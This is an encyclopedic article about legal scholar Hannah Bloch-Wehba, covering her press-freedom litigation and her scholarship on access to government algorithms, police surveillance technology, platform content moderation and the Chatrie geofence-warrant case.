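# Hannah Bloch-Wehba: legal scholar of technology, transparency and algorithmic governance

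## Education, press-freedom practice and academic career

Hannah Bloch-Wehba is an American legal scholar and Professor of Law at Texas A&M University School of Law, where she teaches constitutional law, criminal procedure, and law and technology. She writes about how governments and technology companies use technology to govern people, and how the public can find out about it and object. Before becoming an academic, she represented journalists, often in disputes over government secrecy.

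Many online biographies still list Bloch-Wehba by her earlier rank, associate professor. The newer ones, Just Security's *Hannah Bloch-Wehba* and Tech Policy Press' *Hannah Bloch-Wehba*, list her as a professor. Both also list her as an affiliated fellow of the Information Society Project at Yale Law School, an affiliated scholar of the Policing Project at New York University (NYU) School of Law, and an advisory board member of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group. Older biographies include a fellowship at the Center for Democracy & Technology. It has probably lapsed, since neither newer biography includes it, although Brooklyn Law School's *Hannah Bloch-Wehba* does. Brooklyn also lists her as a visiting professor of law, without dates.

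### Law school and the Reporters Committee

Bloch-Wehba earned her first degree at the University of Texas at Austin and her law degree at NYU in 2013. At NYU she held a scholarship in international law and security and was senior articles editor of the *Journal of International Law and Politics*. She then worked as a litigation associate at the law firm Baker Botts in Houston.

She then became the first Stanton Foundation fellow on national security and the free press at the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a Washington nonprofit that defends journalists' legal rights. She represented journalists and media organisations in federal matters about access to information, privacy and surveillance, according to Stanford Law School's *2020 Stanford/Harvard/Yale Junior Faculty Forum*.

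Much of a media-access lawyer's work is getting records from a government reluctant to release them. US law offers two main ways to do this.

One is freedom of information law, meaning the federal Freedom of Information Act and its state counterparts. Anyone can ask a public agency for its records, and reporters have no special right to them. The agency must hand over the records unless a statutory exemption applies, such as the one for properly classified information. If the agency refuses or never answers, the requester can sue. In August 2015 the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2015) and the Associated Press sued the Justice Department and the FBI for records of the FBI's practice of impersonating journalists to plant surveillance software on suspects' computers. The suit is an example of transparency litigation, which seeks information about a government practice without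 asking the court to rule on whether the practice is legal.

Another exemption covers trade secrets. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that a company keeps confidential and the law protects from disclosure, such as a formula, a manufacturing process or a program's source code. Unlike a patent, which requires the inventor to publish the invention, a trade secret lasts only as long as it stays secret. Its owner therefore has good reason to resist requests to see it, which becomes a public problem when the owner's customer is a government agency.

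The federal Freedom of Information Act does not apply to the courts, so lawyers seeking access to them rely on the First Amendment right of access, which allows the public to attend many court proceedings and read many court records. This right is not in the text of the First Amendment, but the Supreme Court recognised it in 1980 in *Richmond Newspapers v. Virginia*, a case about a closed criminal trial. Newspapers pursued much of the litigation that developed it.

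### The Yale clinic and two of its cases

From 2016 to 2018 Bloch-Wehba was a supervising attorney in Yale Law School's Media Freedom and Information Access Clinic, where law students represent journalists and others for free. She was also a clinical lecturer, research scholar and Stanton Foundation First Amendment Fellow. The students she supervised worked on foreign-intelligence surveillance and, according to Drexel University's *Cyberlaw Expert Hannah Bloch-Wehba Joins Faculty* (2018), on censorship at the military commissions at Guantánamo Bay.

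One case concerned the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978 to rule on government applications for electronic surveillance of foreign powers and their agents. The court normally sits in secret. Edward Snowden's leaks in June 2013 revealed that it had gone beyond individual applications and approved whole programmes of mass collection. In the process, its judges had written opinions on what the surveillance statutes and the Constitution permit, but very few people outside the government could read them.

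In *Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union*, dated 19 October 2016, Schulz, Bloch-Wehba and colleagues (2016) asked the court to release every opinion containing a novel or significant interpretation of law from 11 September 2001 to 2 June 2015, the day the USA FREEDOM Act became law. The Act directs the government to publish such opinions as far as practicable, but the government held that this duty did not apply to older ones. The lawyers cited an estimate that 25 to 30 significant rulings from the decade to mid-2013 were still sealed. The subjects they listed included government malware, orders forcing companies to weaken their own encryption, and an order that Reuters had revealed two weeks earlier, which required Yahoo to scan all incoming email for a particular digital signature.

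The legal argument relied on a two-part test that courts use to decide whether the right of access applies. The first part, "experience," concerns whether this kind of proceeding or record has traditionally been open. Schulz and colleagues argued that courts have regularly let the public read opinions that interpret statutes and the Constitution. The second part, "logic," is whether openness helps the institution do its work. They argued that publication would improve the court's functioning and its reputation for fairness, and let citizens see how surveillance law operates.

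The right is qualified, so even when both parts of the test are met, the government can keep a record secret if it shows a substantial probability of harm to a compelling interest and no other way to protect that interest. The secrecy must also be narrow and effective. In practice, the lawyers were asking for redacted opinions, in which the government could black out whatever met this standard and the rest of the legal reasoning would be public.

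The outcome depended largely on whether the court's opinions were compared with those of American courts in general, which are open, or with its own past opinions, which were almost never public. In early 2020 the court chose the second comparison and held that, because it was a specialised national-security court, the public had no First Amendment right of access to its opinions, as the ACLU recounts. Later that year the court and its court of review went further and held that they lacked jurisdiction even to consider such motions. The 2016 motion had relied on a 2007 ruling in which the same court said it could hear claims to its own records. *Movants' Opening Brief in Response to the Court's Order* (Schulz, Bloch-Wehba and colleagues, 2018) had addressed the court's jurisdiction in a related case about bulk collection. On 1 November 2021, three years after Bloch-Wehba left Yale, the Supreme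 Court declined to take up the dispute, over a written dissent.

Her side lost on the constitutional question, but the wider campaign did get some documents released. In September 2013, before she arrived, the surveillance court partly granted an earlier motion by the ACLU and the Yale clinic. The court also began to publish more of its opinions after the Snowden leaks.

The other case, which went better, concerned the Forensic Statistical Tool, a program New York City's crime lab had developed to analyse DNA mixtures from several people. For a given suspect, it calculated a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the mixture than if he did not. In the federal prosecution of Kevin Johnson for gun possession, the ratio was 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other. The lab used the program in about 1,350 cases over five and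 a half years, and about 50 other jurisdictions sent the lab samples. When defence lawyers asked for the source code, the lab refused, saying it was proprietary.

Judge Valerie Caproni was the first to order the lab to give the code to the defence, but she barred the defence's lawyers and experts from discussing or sharing it. Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist who examined the code for Johnson, wrote that its correctness "should be seriously questioned". The public could read only part of his affidavit. In September 2017 the news organisation ProPublica, with the help of the Yale clinic, asked Caproni to lift the restriction, and she did so in October. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* quotes Bloch-Wehba, the supervising attorney, as saying that this mattered because police and prosecutors were relying more and more on algorithmic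 tools, and the press and public needed the information to hold them accountable. ProPublica then put the code online.

According to an affidavit by Eugene Lien, a technical leader at the lab, staff had found a problem in the program's mathematics soon after they began using it in 2011. They took it offline, rewrote portions of it and put it back into use after a "performance check". They did not repeat the full validation study or tell the state's oversight commission. Defence lawyers suspected that the rewrite had caused a flaw Adams identified, which was that the program excluded potentially valuable data from its calculation. The lab stood by its science and treated Adams's criticisms as cosmetic.

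The ruling is a weaker precedent than it appears, because the lab did not oppose ProPublica's motion and was a public body that had already replaced the program with a newer one. A private vendor with a product on the market has much more to lose, and in the same months defendants elsewhere were still fighting for access to commercial DNA software. The case nonetheless has most of the elements discussed in "Access to Algorithms" (2020), the article that established Bloch-Wehba's reputation in this field: a government agency, a program that affects people's liberty, and a claim that the code should stay secret.

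### Academic posts

She joined Drexel University's Thomas R. Kline School of Law in Philadelphia as an assistant professor in 2018 and moved to Texas A&M as an associate professor in 2020. The Institute for Advanced Study's entry *Hannah Bloch-Wehba* dates her associate professorship to 2020–2024, but the Institute wrote it before she arrived there, so 2024 may not be the year of her promotion. The Harvard/Yale/Stanford Junior Faculty Forum, which chooses papers by anonymous peer review, has selected her work twice.

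Her visiting posts reflect a shift in interest from government secrecy to the blurred line between government and the technology industry. In 2022 she held a fellowship from the Weizenbaum Institute, a German centre for research on the digital society. According to the institute's *New Fellow*, her project there concerned how technological change affects the divide between public and private in US constitutional law. She spent 2024–2025 as a member of the School of Social Science at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where she planned to begin a book on technology and public power. In 2025 she was also the Microsoft Visiting Professor at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy.

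### "Policing Press Freedom"

Bloch-Wehba has kept writing about the press as a sympathetic critic. In *The Ideology of Press Freedom* (2024), she criticised the kind of law she used to practise. She argued that news organisations' attachment to objectivity narrows their legal strategy, so that they will sue over transparency or newsgathering but mostly stay out of civil rights disputes, where they might look like a party to the story.

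Bloch-Wehba's essay "Policing Press Freedom" applies this idea to the police. She criticizes "press exceptionalism", the view that the law should give the press special protection from rules that bind everyone else. The essay appears in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Hannah Bloch-Wehba* and in *The Future of Press Freedom*, published by Cambridge University Press.

Some such protection already exists. After the Supreme Court refused in *Branzburg v. Hayes* to recognise an absolute right to conceal sources from a grand jury, many states passed shield laws, and forty now have them. After the Court upheld a police search of a student newspaper's offices in *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily*, Congress passed the Privacy Protection Act of 1980, which generally requires investigators to demand documents by subpoena, which the recipient can contest, rather than use a search warrant.

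Bloch-Wehba accepts that these rules work tolerably well for their original purpose of stopping the state from turning reporters into witnesses against other people, but objects that they do little when the reporter is the suspect. American criminal law is so broad that ordinary newsgathering can look like receiving stolen property, trespass or soliciting a leak. Once investigators allege a crime by the journalist, many of the procedural protections no longer apply. In 2010 the FBI applied for a search warrant in a leak case and described the Fox News reporter James Rosen as a possible co-conspirator, which let it seize his emails. This became public only in 2013, and the government never charged him. In 2019 San Francisco police searched the home and office of Bryan Carmody, a freelance journalist who had a leaked report on a public official's death, on the theory that he had received stolen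 property. Carmody later received a $369,000 settlement.

She also thinks special rights for the press have drawbacks. If reporters may ignore an order to disperse at a protest but demonstrators may not, the police can focus on arresting demonstrators, and the press has less reason to object. She would rather limit police power in ways that protect everyone who speaks, through changes to how police handle protests, an end to qualified immunity (the doctrine that shields officials from many civil rights suits), and class actions against police departments that repeatedly interfere with newsgathering. Her model is the right to record officials in public, which reporters need but which belongs to everyone.

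Bloch-Wehba gives little weight to the common objection to press exceptionalism that nobody can say who counts as a journalist. Courts have applied press exemptions for decades, and in 2020 a judge in Portland protected journalists at protests by telling police to look for press passes and marked clothing.

Her evidence shows that special protections can fail, but it is weaker on how often they do. Carmody's case is public because the police went ahead with the search. If a department's lawyers called off a search because of the 1980 Act, there would be no such record, so we cannot infer from a few notorious raids how many searches the Act prevented. Her own programme also depends on institutions that have shown little interest in it. The federal shield bill, a much more modest proposal, died in Congress after Donald Trump urged Republicans to block it. She concedes that litigation to settle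 the rights of newsgatherers could, before judges who defer to the police, leave reporters with less protection than they have under the present uncertainty.

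## Public access to government algorithms and police technology

The Yale clinic's motion asked one unusual court to publish its opinions. In *Exposing Secret Searches*, Bloch-Wehba (2018) made a similar argument about the ordinary courts that approve electronic surveillance in criminal cases, which often keep the applications and orders sealed indefinitely. She argued that the First Amendment right of access covers these records once an investigation is over. On the "experience" part of the test, she pointed out that searches historically took place in public, with neighbours watching and even taking part, and that they became secret with the arrival of communications technology. On the "logic" part, she argued that openness would be especially useful here because the public has almost no other way to learn how much surveillance goes on or what the government thinks the law allows. In Northern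 Virginia and Washington, D.C., only one application in a thousand becomes public, according to the Benton Institute's *US courts*.

The courts have since moved partly towards the result she argued for, but on different legal grounds. The journalist Jason Leopold and the Reporters Committee had asked the federal court in Washington to unseal surveillance files from closed investigations. In 2018 the court found no First Amendment right to them, according to Midpage's *In re Jason Leopold*, and it refused much of the request because unsealing would take too much work. Justia's *In re*, the docket of the appeal, lists Bloch-Wehba alongside former magistrate judges, other scholars and news organisations. In 2020 the appeals court ruled for Leopold on the older common-law right of access to court records. Garland wrote the opinion, *In the Matter of the Application of Jason Leopold*. He compared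 the lower court's reasoning to closing a famous trial because of the cost of crowd control, in a passage that the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press quotes in *Federal court issues win for public access*. A common-law right is less secure than a constitutional one because a legislature can override it by statute.

### "Access to Algorithms"

In *Access to Algorithms*, Bloch-Wehba (2020) turned from court files to algorithmic governance, the use of automated systems by public bodies to make or guide decisions about people. Agencies often lack the money to build these systems, so they buy them from companies under contracts that treat the method as a trade secret. When someone loses a benefit or a job and asks why, the agency replies that the method is proprietary. That person must then sue, often with an overstretched legal-aid lawyer, and may win an explanation that is not made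 public.

She proposes using the "law of access", her term for freedom of information law and the First Amendment right of access taken together. Anyone can invoke it, including people the system has never affected. According to notes on a 2019 interview by 3 Geeks and a Law Blog, she thinks algorithms can relieve overloaded agencies, but that there is no good way yet to show they are fairer than what came before.

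Her best example comes from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. One West Virginia Medicaid scheme paid for home care for people with severe disabilities who might otherwise have to live in an institution. A contractor, APS Healthcare, assessed each person once a year and used a proprietary algorithm to turn the results into a budget. Its letters gave the figure without explanation. Some budgets fell by tens of thousands of dollars in a year, although the recipients' conditions were stable. Tara R., a 27-year-old woman with cerebral palsy and a severe intellectual disability, had her benefits cut in 2014 from about $130,000 to about $72,000, and had to leave her family home for an emergency care facility and then a group home. Appeals were useless, because the contractor said it could not exceed the algorithm's budget and the hearing officers deferred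 to it.

A group of recipients sued in 2015. The state had not disclosed which factors the algorithm used, how it weighted them, or its overall method. In September 2016 a federal court held that this fell short of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because people cannot contest a number without knowing where it came from. The court barred the state from using the algorithm but did not order anyone to publish it. West Virginia replaced it with a matrix based on each person's living situation and answers to specific questions, and promised to make the matrix public. Recipients could then dispute both the answers and how the state applied the matrix to them.

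In a similar case, Idaho called its budget method a trade secret, even though, as Simmons (2020) points out in *Medicaid Algorithmic Opacity and a Transparent Solution*, the tool was the government's own. The state offered to show the plaintiffs the method if they promised to discuss it only in their appeals and court cases. They refused, citing a federal requirement that the method be "open to public inspection". In 2012 the state agreed to give the tool and its supporting documents to any participant who asked, and most of the same material to any member of the public under Idaho's records law.

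The Idaho plaintiffs turned down what Bloch-Wehba calls "atomized disclosure," in which the affected person learns the method on condition of telling nobody else. She thinks such deals leave out the public, though many scholars had seen them as a fair compromise between due process and trade secrecy. A case in Houston supports her. The school district there scored its teachers with software from the company SAS that used students' test results, and at least twelve teachers lost their jobs under the policy. When the teachers' union sued, SAS let the union's lawyers and experts see the source code under a court order forbidding them to share it. After the union mentioned its expert's report in a post on its website, SAS asked the court to hold the union in contempt, although the post contained no trade secrets. The court refused, and in 2017 the district settled and gave up the software. Unlike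 the union, a person living on disability benefits probably could not have afforded such a fight.

Bloch-Wehba sees three functions for the law of access. It moves the burden of challenging secrecy from the people a system harms, who are often poor, to the press and the public. It calls into question contracts in which agencies promise vendors secrecy, because an agency cannot simply sign away its duty to disclose. It also supports public debate about whether government should use these systems at all. She hopes this debate will lead agencies to publish how the systems work without waiting for a request.

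Simmons calls this "a uniquely practical solution", but his review appeared in Jotwell, a journal in which scholars write about work they like, so he was unlikely to test the argument hard there. His claim is also more a prediction than a finding. The West Virginians and the Houston teachers won on due process, and the Idaho plaintiffs won on due process and a Medicaid statute. None of them won because of a public records request. Bloch-Wehba herself says open records laws were "fairly untested" against proprietary decision-making tools.

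### Trade secrets and other exemptions

The federal Freedom of Information Act covers only records an agency controls. Courts look mainly at whether the agency has used or relied on the record, and Bloch-Wehba infers that software at the core of a government decision should usually count as an agency record. But one federal court held that a legal database the Justice Department had licensed from a publisher was not an agency record. Houston is a harder case because SAS would not let even the school district see its algorithms. A request to the district could have produced the contract and the teachers' scores, but could hardly have produced code the district had never held.

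Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. From 1974, the leading test allowed an agency to withhold commercial information if disclosure was likely to cause the supplier substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in the future. In June 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, the Supreme Court dropped the requirement of competitive harm. It is now enough that the owner customarily and actually keeps the information private and the government has promised to keep it private. This seriously weakens her argument, because a vendor and an agency can largely meet the new test by signing a confidentiality clause.

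Bloch-Wehba replies that Congress wrote the exemption to protect what businesses tell the government about themselves, such as sales statistics and customer lists, not the methods the government uses to decide people's rights. This is a persuasive reading of the law's purpose, but in 2019 the Court was unwilling to add conditions to the text on the basis of purpose. State law may offer her a better answer, because the Medicaid, school and police systems she discusses belong mostly to state and local bodies, which the federal Act does not cover. Connecticut, for example, forbids its agencies to make contracts that impair the public's right to see records.

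Agencies can also claim that a record is part of their private deliberations, which Exemption 5 protects. That claim looks weak for software. When a newspaper asked how the assessor in Cook County, Illinois, valued homes for property tax, the office said its computer model was part of its deliberations. A court disagreed and treated the records as factual.

The article does not analyse the exemption that matters most for police technology, which lets agencies withhold law-enforcement techniques if disclosure could help people evade the law. New York police have made similar arguments under state law. They told one court that releasing their database of street stops would let criminals work out how officers move around the city. The judge ordered its release, noting that the police had already given copies to at least two outside organisations. But the police have reportedly refused, also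 on security grounds, every request from New Yorkers asking whether they are in the city's gang database.

All this suggests that a vendor's source code will often stay secret under the exemptions, while contracts, policies, audits and test results are much easier to get. In a suit by the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal advocacy group, New York police said that releasing audits and test results for predictive policing software would expose the trade secrets of Palantir and other vendors. The court rejected the claim as unfounded.

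### What disclosed code can show

Many of the scholars Bloch-Wehba was answering doubted that disclosure would help even where the law allowed it, because few people can read source code. But experts can read it and tell everyone else what they found, as happened with New York's DNA software. In Houston, the union's expert read the code and concluded that teachers had no meaningful way to verify their scores. Still, the West Virginia matrix probably helped the people affected more than any code would have, since they could check it against their own circumstances.

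Code reveals less when a system uses machine learning, because its behaviour depends on numbers learned from data and not on rules a programmer wrote. Bloch-Wehba set this problem aside in 2020 because machine learning was not yet widespread in government decision-making. This was a large omission, and she returned to it the next year in *Transparency's AI Problem* (Bloch-Wehba 2021), where she was much less hopeful about the laws she had recommended. She argued that freedom of information law has only a "limited capacity" to produce accountability. It works poorly when government is privatised or when companies use it for their own purposes, and it mostly requires somebody to request the information. She called for rethinking its basic commitment to disclosing agency records and for oversight that is independent of vendors and represents the people affected. Others have since raised similar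 doubts about rules for private developers. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) cites an argument that disclosure duties can be easy to adopt and still give consumers no protection they can act on.

Data about a system's results can reveal more than its code. In 2018 ProPublica used a records request to get Chicago's gang database with the names removed. It listed more than 128,000 people. Over a hundred were supposedly older than 70, and several older than 100, so people could see that something was wrong without understanding the software.

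### "Visible Policing"

*Visible Policing* (Bloch-Wehba, 2021) includes the Chicago request among many others and explains why so much information about police technology comes out through records requests and lawsuits. Bloch-Wehba starts with the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. She points out that it forces the police to share information, in addition to its more familiar role of protecting privacy. To search a house, officers generally need a warrant, so they must first tell a judge what they want and why. The occupant learns of the search, and the paperwork usually becomes public afterwards. If the case goes to trial, the defendant can ask the court to exclude evidence from an unlawful search.

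Much modern surveillance avoids all of this. Courts have consistently held that using automatic licence plate readers, which are cameras that log passing cars and check them against a list, is not a "search". Police therefore need no warrant, and drivers may never learn that they were tracked. Asking a court to exclude evidence helps only people who are charged, and few people caught up in mass surveillance are. Similarly, only six percent of stops under New York's stop-and-frisk programme led to an arrest.

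Secrecy orders and purchasing practices hide still more. Investigators with a warrant for someone's emails take it to the email provider, and can get a court order forbidding the provider to tell the customer. Microsoft said it had received almost 2,600 such orders in 18 months. When Microsoft sued, the court held that it could not assert its customers' Fourth Amendment rights, and the customers could hardly sue over searches they did not know about. Police departments often buy new tools under nondisclosure agreements with the vendors, without telling the city council.

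This is why transparency litigation has become important in policing. Bloch-Wehba calls it criminal procedure's "shadow docket", borrowing a phrase that other scholars use for Supreme Court orders issued outside the Court's regular argued cases. The judge in such a suit never rules on the police practice, but journalists may report on the released records, council members may hold hearings about them, and civil rights lawyers may use them as evidence for constitutional claims.

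In 2007, for example, New York police revealed that they had stopped over half a million people under their stop-and-frisk programme. They then commissioned a study from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and gave it access to their database. RAND concluded that the raw figures exaggerated racial bias. When the City Council asked for the same database for its own analysis, the police refused. The New York Civil Liberties Union sued under the state's records law and won. According to Bloch-Wehba, records that courts forced the police to release in such cases became the basis of successful class actions.

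The effect of the records suits on later reform is hard to separate from that of protests, elections and the class actions, which all pushed for change too. Bloch-Wehba calls transparency litigation "a deeply flawed mechanism for actually reining in policing" and says people use it because they have few other ways to get into court. She also concedes that it is slow, that a handful of well-funded groups bring most of the cases, and that it may make police less candid in what they write down. One research review she cites found no consistent link between transparency and public trust. That finding matters less to her than it would to police leaders, because many of the groups that sue want to reduce police power and have no interest in increasing public trust in it.

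### Legislation or lawsuits

In "Access to Algorithms", Bloch-Wehba calls for new statutes, but much of the article is about rights that already exist and that people enforce in court. She praises a Washington State bill that would have banned nondisclosure clauses in contracts for automated decision systems and opened the systems to outside audit. She also prefers a general duty to publish over leaving each injured person to sue. According to Fordham Law News' *When Algorithms Control Justice, Who Can Check The Math?* (2019), the legal news service Law360 reported before publication that the article considered "legislation, not litigation" the best way to ensure transparency. That description fits her support for new statutes but not the article's attention to rights enforced in court.

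Statutes can make agencies create information, which records suits cannot do. Freedom of information law covers only records that already exist, so if nobody has tested a system for errors, there are no results to request. New York City's POST Act, which the council passed in June 2020, requires the police to write an impact assessment for each surveillance technology they use. The act took over three years to pass and gives the council no power to approve or reject a purchase. Stronger laws in Seattle, Nashville and elsewhere require police to get approval before they buy surveillance technology.

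But the police do not always obey disclosure laws. In 2018 New York required them to publish figures on arrests for subway fare evasion at each station, and they left out most of the city's 472 stations. Rory Lancman, the council member who had introduced the law, filed a records request for the missing figures. The police refused, saying the numbers would reveal where officers were deployed. He sued, and the judge called that fear "speculative at best, and improbable at worst". Lancman needed a records suit to get what his own law required, which is good evidence that legislation cannot replace litigation.

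### From disclosure to control

All of these methods let the agency and its vendor choose the system, while outsiders find out about it and object. In *Algorithmic Governance from the Bottom Up*, Bloch-Wehba (2022) studies three cases in which technology workers and social movements resisted tools that expand surveillance and send public money to private companies. Because the state and the companies work closely together, these movements had to apply pressure both inside and outside firms. She thinks most proposals for accountable algorithms, including ethics rules and transparency requirements, still privilege companies and elite institutions and push the movements' demands aside. She wants workers and the public to have more say in how firms and government work together.

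This goes much further than her 2020 position. A resident who learns how a gang database works may still want it gone, and a right to read the records does not give her a vote on it. But anyone can file a records request without claiming to speak for others, whereas people who want to control a system have to show why they should be the ones to decide. Engineers at a technology company, for example, may share few interests with the people their software monitors. Cotter (2024), in *Epistemic-Democratic Tension in the Bottom-Up Governance of Algorithms*, supports bottom-up governance of online platforms' algorithms but identifies a conflict between including everyone and relying on people with expertise. Bloch-Wehba had already warned in 2021 that police officers might be so hostile to a community board that it would get less information from them than a city council would. The board would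 then need the power to demand records, and probably a lawyer to enforce it.

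## Corporate control over speech, personal data and police investigations

Since 2018, Bloch-Wehba has been writing about the many public decisions that private companies now make. Records requests and oversight boards work on public agencies but are much less useful when a company makes the decision. She argues that large online platforms govern speech and personal data, often under pressure from governments, and that the public has little say over either the companies or that pressure.

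### Platforms as regulators

In August 2018 the European Union's security commissioner, Julian King, said the EU was drafting a law to make platforms remove terrorist material within an hour. In *Terrorist Speech and Global Platform Governance*, Bloch-Wehba (2018) found this unsurprising, because the European Commission had spent years pressing platforms to join "voluntary" removal schemes. The EU adopted a one-hour rule in 2021.

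Voluntary removal often works through a platform's own rules. A court order to delete a post normally rests on one country's law, but a platform's terms of service can forbid lawful speech and apply everywhere. European police forces have set up "internet referral units" that report posts as violations of those terms. If the platform agrees, it can remove the post worldwide, including in countries where the post is legal, without review by a judge.

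In *Global Platform Governance*, Bloch-Wehba (2019) called platforms "privately owned bureaucracies". They write detailed rules on matters such as hate speech and decide individual disputes under them. An American government agency that did this would usually have to publish its draft rules, take comments, give reasons and defend itself in court. Platforms did very little of this. Bloch-Wehba thought private governance needed the same safeguards, though she noted that legal obstacles prevent platforms from adopting some. She did not conclude that private governance is always illegitimate.

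Bloch-Wehba (2020) then turned to the software that enforces the rules. *Automation in Moderation* examines laws such as Germany's Network Enforcement Act and Australia's 2019 statute on violent videos, which require platforms to remove illegal material quickly but leave the method to them. Platforms use filters because they have too many posts to review by hand in the time allowed. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry group, runs a shared database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images and videos. Once the database contains a video's hash, every member can block copies automatically. But a hash identifies only the file, so the filter treats a copy the same way whether a recruiter or a human rights group posted it.

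Bloch-Wehba thinks these laws are more likely to entrench large technology companies than to make them take responsibility, as supporters say they will. She argues that a government that relies on a company's filters comes to need the company. She would require platforms to notify users and publish more about what they remove, under independent oversight. Bridy (2020) praised the article in *Moderation's Excess*, another favourable Jotwell review.

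The best evidence of the state's role in platforms' control over speech is in *Content Moderation as Surveillance*, where Bloch-Wehba (2021) describes the London police's campaign against drill, a style of rap with violent lyrics. During a rise in knife crime, the head of the Metropolitan Police pressed platforms to take drill videos down. YouTube wrote special policies on videos related to knife crime and gave the police a direct way to flag them. By mid-2019 the police had more than 2,000 music videos in a database and had filed 154 removal requests, and YouTube had deleted 130 videos, though no law had required it to.

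Her other examples are less clear. In 2020 Facebook deleted false rumours that activists had started wildfires in Oregon, after police complained that the rumours were hindering evacuations. Bloch-Wehba suggests that police needs explain why Facebook acted so much faster than it had on other misinformation. That is plausible, but a company worried about its reputation might have done the same. She admits that the two motives are hard to tell apart. Platforms also refuse government requests. In 2012 the White House asked YouTube to review "Innocence of Muslims", an anti-Islamic film that had set off violent protests abroad, and YouTube kept it up for American viewers.

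Bloch-Wehba objects to treating content moderation as a purely private matter, for which platforms answer to their shareholders at most, when the police have helped to shape it. She does not think the Constitution should apply every time a platform removes something the government dislikes. Companies and governments often want the same thing, and she sees nothing inherently suspicious in that.

### Moderation as a source of evidence

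Filters also create records of the people whose uploads they block. Bloch-Wehba imagines a user who tries to upload a television news report about the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a banned militant group. YouTube's filter wrongly flags it as terrorist propaganda and blocks it. A law enforcement agency then demands the details of everyone who has tried to upload prohibited terrorist videos. The user ends up on a police list, even though the video was harmless and nobody saw it.

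The example is hypothetical, but the government has made similarly broad demands. In 2017 it obtained a warrant for records about a huge number of visitors to a website used to organise protests against Donald Trump's inauguration.

Companies already pass evidence from filters to the police in cases of child sexual abuse. American law does not require platforms to look for abuse images, but many use tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA to compare users' uploads with a database of known ones. When a company finds a match, federal law requires it to tell the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a private organisation with government funding, which informs the police. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government and its agents, and courts have treated companies' voluntary scans as private searches. The police can therefore benefit when companies search an enormous number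 of people's files without a judge's approval.

Few people would want that scanning to stop, but the arrangement is harder to defend for terrorist material, where filters misjudge context more often and the definitions are political. Bloch-Wehba notes that platforms pursued Islamic State and al-Qaeda for years while paying little attention to white nationalists, as did many law enforcement agencies. The industry's hash database is not open to the police, but the EU's 2021 law requires platforms to keep removed terrorist content for six months in case investigators need it.

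Moderation does not always help police, however, because a platform that deletes a post may be deleting evidence. New York police said in 2021 that they used outside software to keep copies of social media posts, partly because platforms routinely remove content and close accounts. Police and platforms are less united than some of Bloch-Wehba's language about their "alignment" implies.

### Google and the geofence warrant

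Her most developed example of corporate control is the geofence warrant, a court order requiring a company to identify the devices that were in a given area during a given period. Police use it to find out who was near a crime scene, whereas an ordinary warrant starts with a suspect or a place to search.

Google could answer such warrants because it held location histories for more than 500 million users. In an August 2026 interview with The Geek in Review, a legal podcast, Bloch-Wehba said Google kept this information by default in a database it called the Sensorvault. Users had at some stage opted in to Google's location services, but how freely they had agreed to this was disputed in court.

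In 2019 a man robbed a bank in Virginia. Security cameras showed him on a phone shortly beforehand, but police could not identify him, so they got a geofence warrant. The Georgetown law professor Christy Lopez (2026), in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning*, describes the three steps Google required. Google first searched its users' accounts for any that had been within 150 metres of the bank during a one-hour period, and found 19. It gave the police the movements of those accounts without names. The detective asked for another hour of data and the identities of all 19, but after some back-and-forth he cut the request to nine accounts and got the extra hour for those. Google then identified three account holders. Two apparently had nothing to do with the robbery. The third was Okello Chatrie, who received a sentence of more than ten years.

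No legislature or court had designed this procedure. Bloch-Wehba (2026), in *Who's Regulating Police Technology*, writes that the police got a warrant because Google would object to any geofence demand without one. She dates that policy to 2020, the year after the robbery, so Google must have started insisting on warrants somewhat earlier, as Lopez's account also suggests. Apple, Uber and Lyft dismissed such demands, and Google was the only company known to comply.

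In the interview, Bloch-Wehba called this "the law of Google". She agrees with Google that the Constitution requires a warrant, but thinks it was not Google's job to decide that.

In 2023 Google announced that it would encrypt location histories and store them on users' devices, so that it could no longer answer most geofence warrants. Bloch-Wehba writes that Google ended this access "by a keystroke", but Vivek Krishnamurthy (2025), in *A Model Framework for Regulating Geofence Warrants*, described the move as still unfinished in June 2025.

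She told The Geek in Review that the change was a win for privacy, because the police cannot search a database that Google no longer has and people who happen to walk past a bank are safer from scrutiny. But she does not count it as a win for democratic control. Google had made the technique possible by keeping the data, set the terms for police use, and then ended it because the requests had become a burden. Voters had no say in these decisions, and Google could go back to storing the data centrally if that became convenient.

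### *Chatrie v. United States*

Chatrie argued that the search had violated the Fourth Amendment. The trial judge agreed that the warrant was unconstitutional but let prosecutors use the evidence, because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit declared all geofence warrants unconstitutional, but in April 2025 several judges of the Fourth Circuit, hearing Chatrie's appeal, concluded that the police had not carried out a "search" at all.

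On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they access a phone user's location history, even if they get it from a company. The ruling further weakened the third-party doctrine, under which people lose constitutional protection for information they share with a business. The Court had already limited that doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which concerned phone companies' records of where a customer's phone had been over several days.

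The Court did not decide whether the warrant in Chatrie's case was valid, and sent that question back to the Fourth Circuit. A valid warrant needs probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence, and it must specify what the police may search. Both requirements are hard to meet when the first step is to look through hundreds of millions of accounts, nearly all belonging to people with no connection to the crime. Chatrie will probably stay in prison whatever the Fourth Circuit decides, because of the good-faith rule.

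Bloch-Wehba published her article on 2 July, three days after the ruling. She reads the ruling to mean that police will ordinarily need a warrant based on probable cause. Lopez, more cautiously, points out that calling something a search only means that it must be reasonable, and that the Court has approved some searches outside criminal investigations on less than ordinary probable cause.

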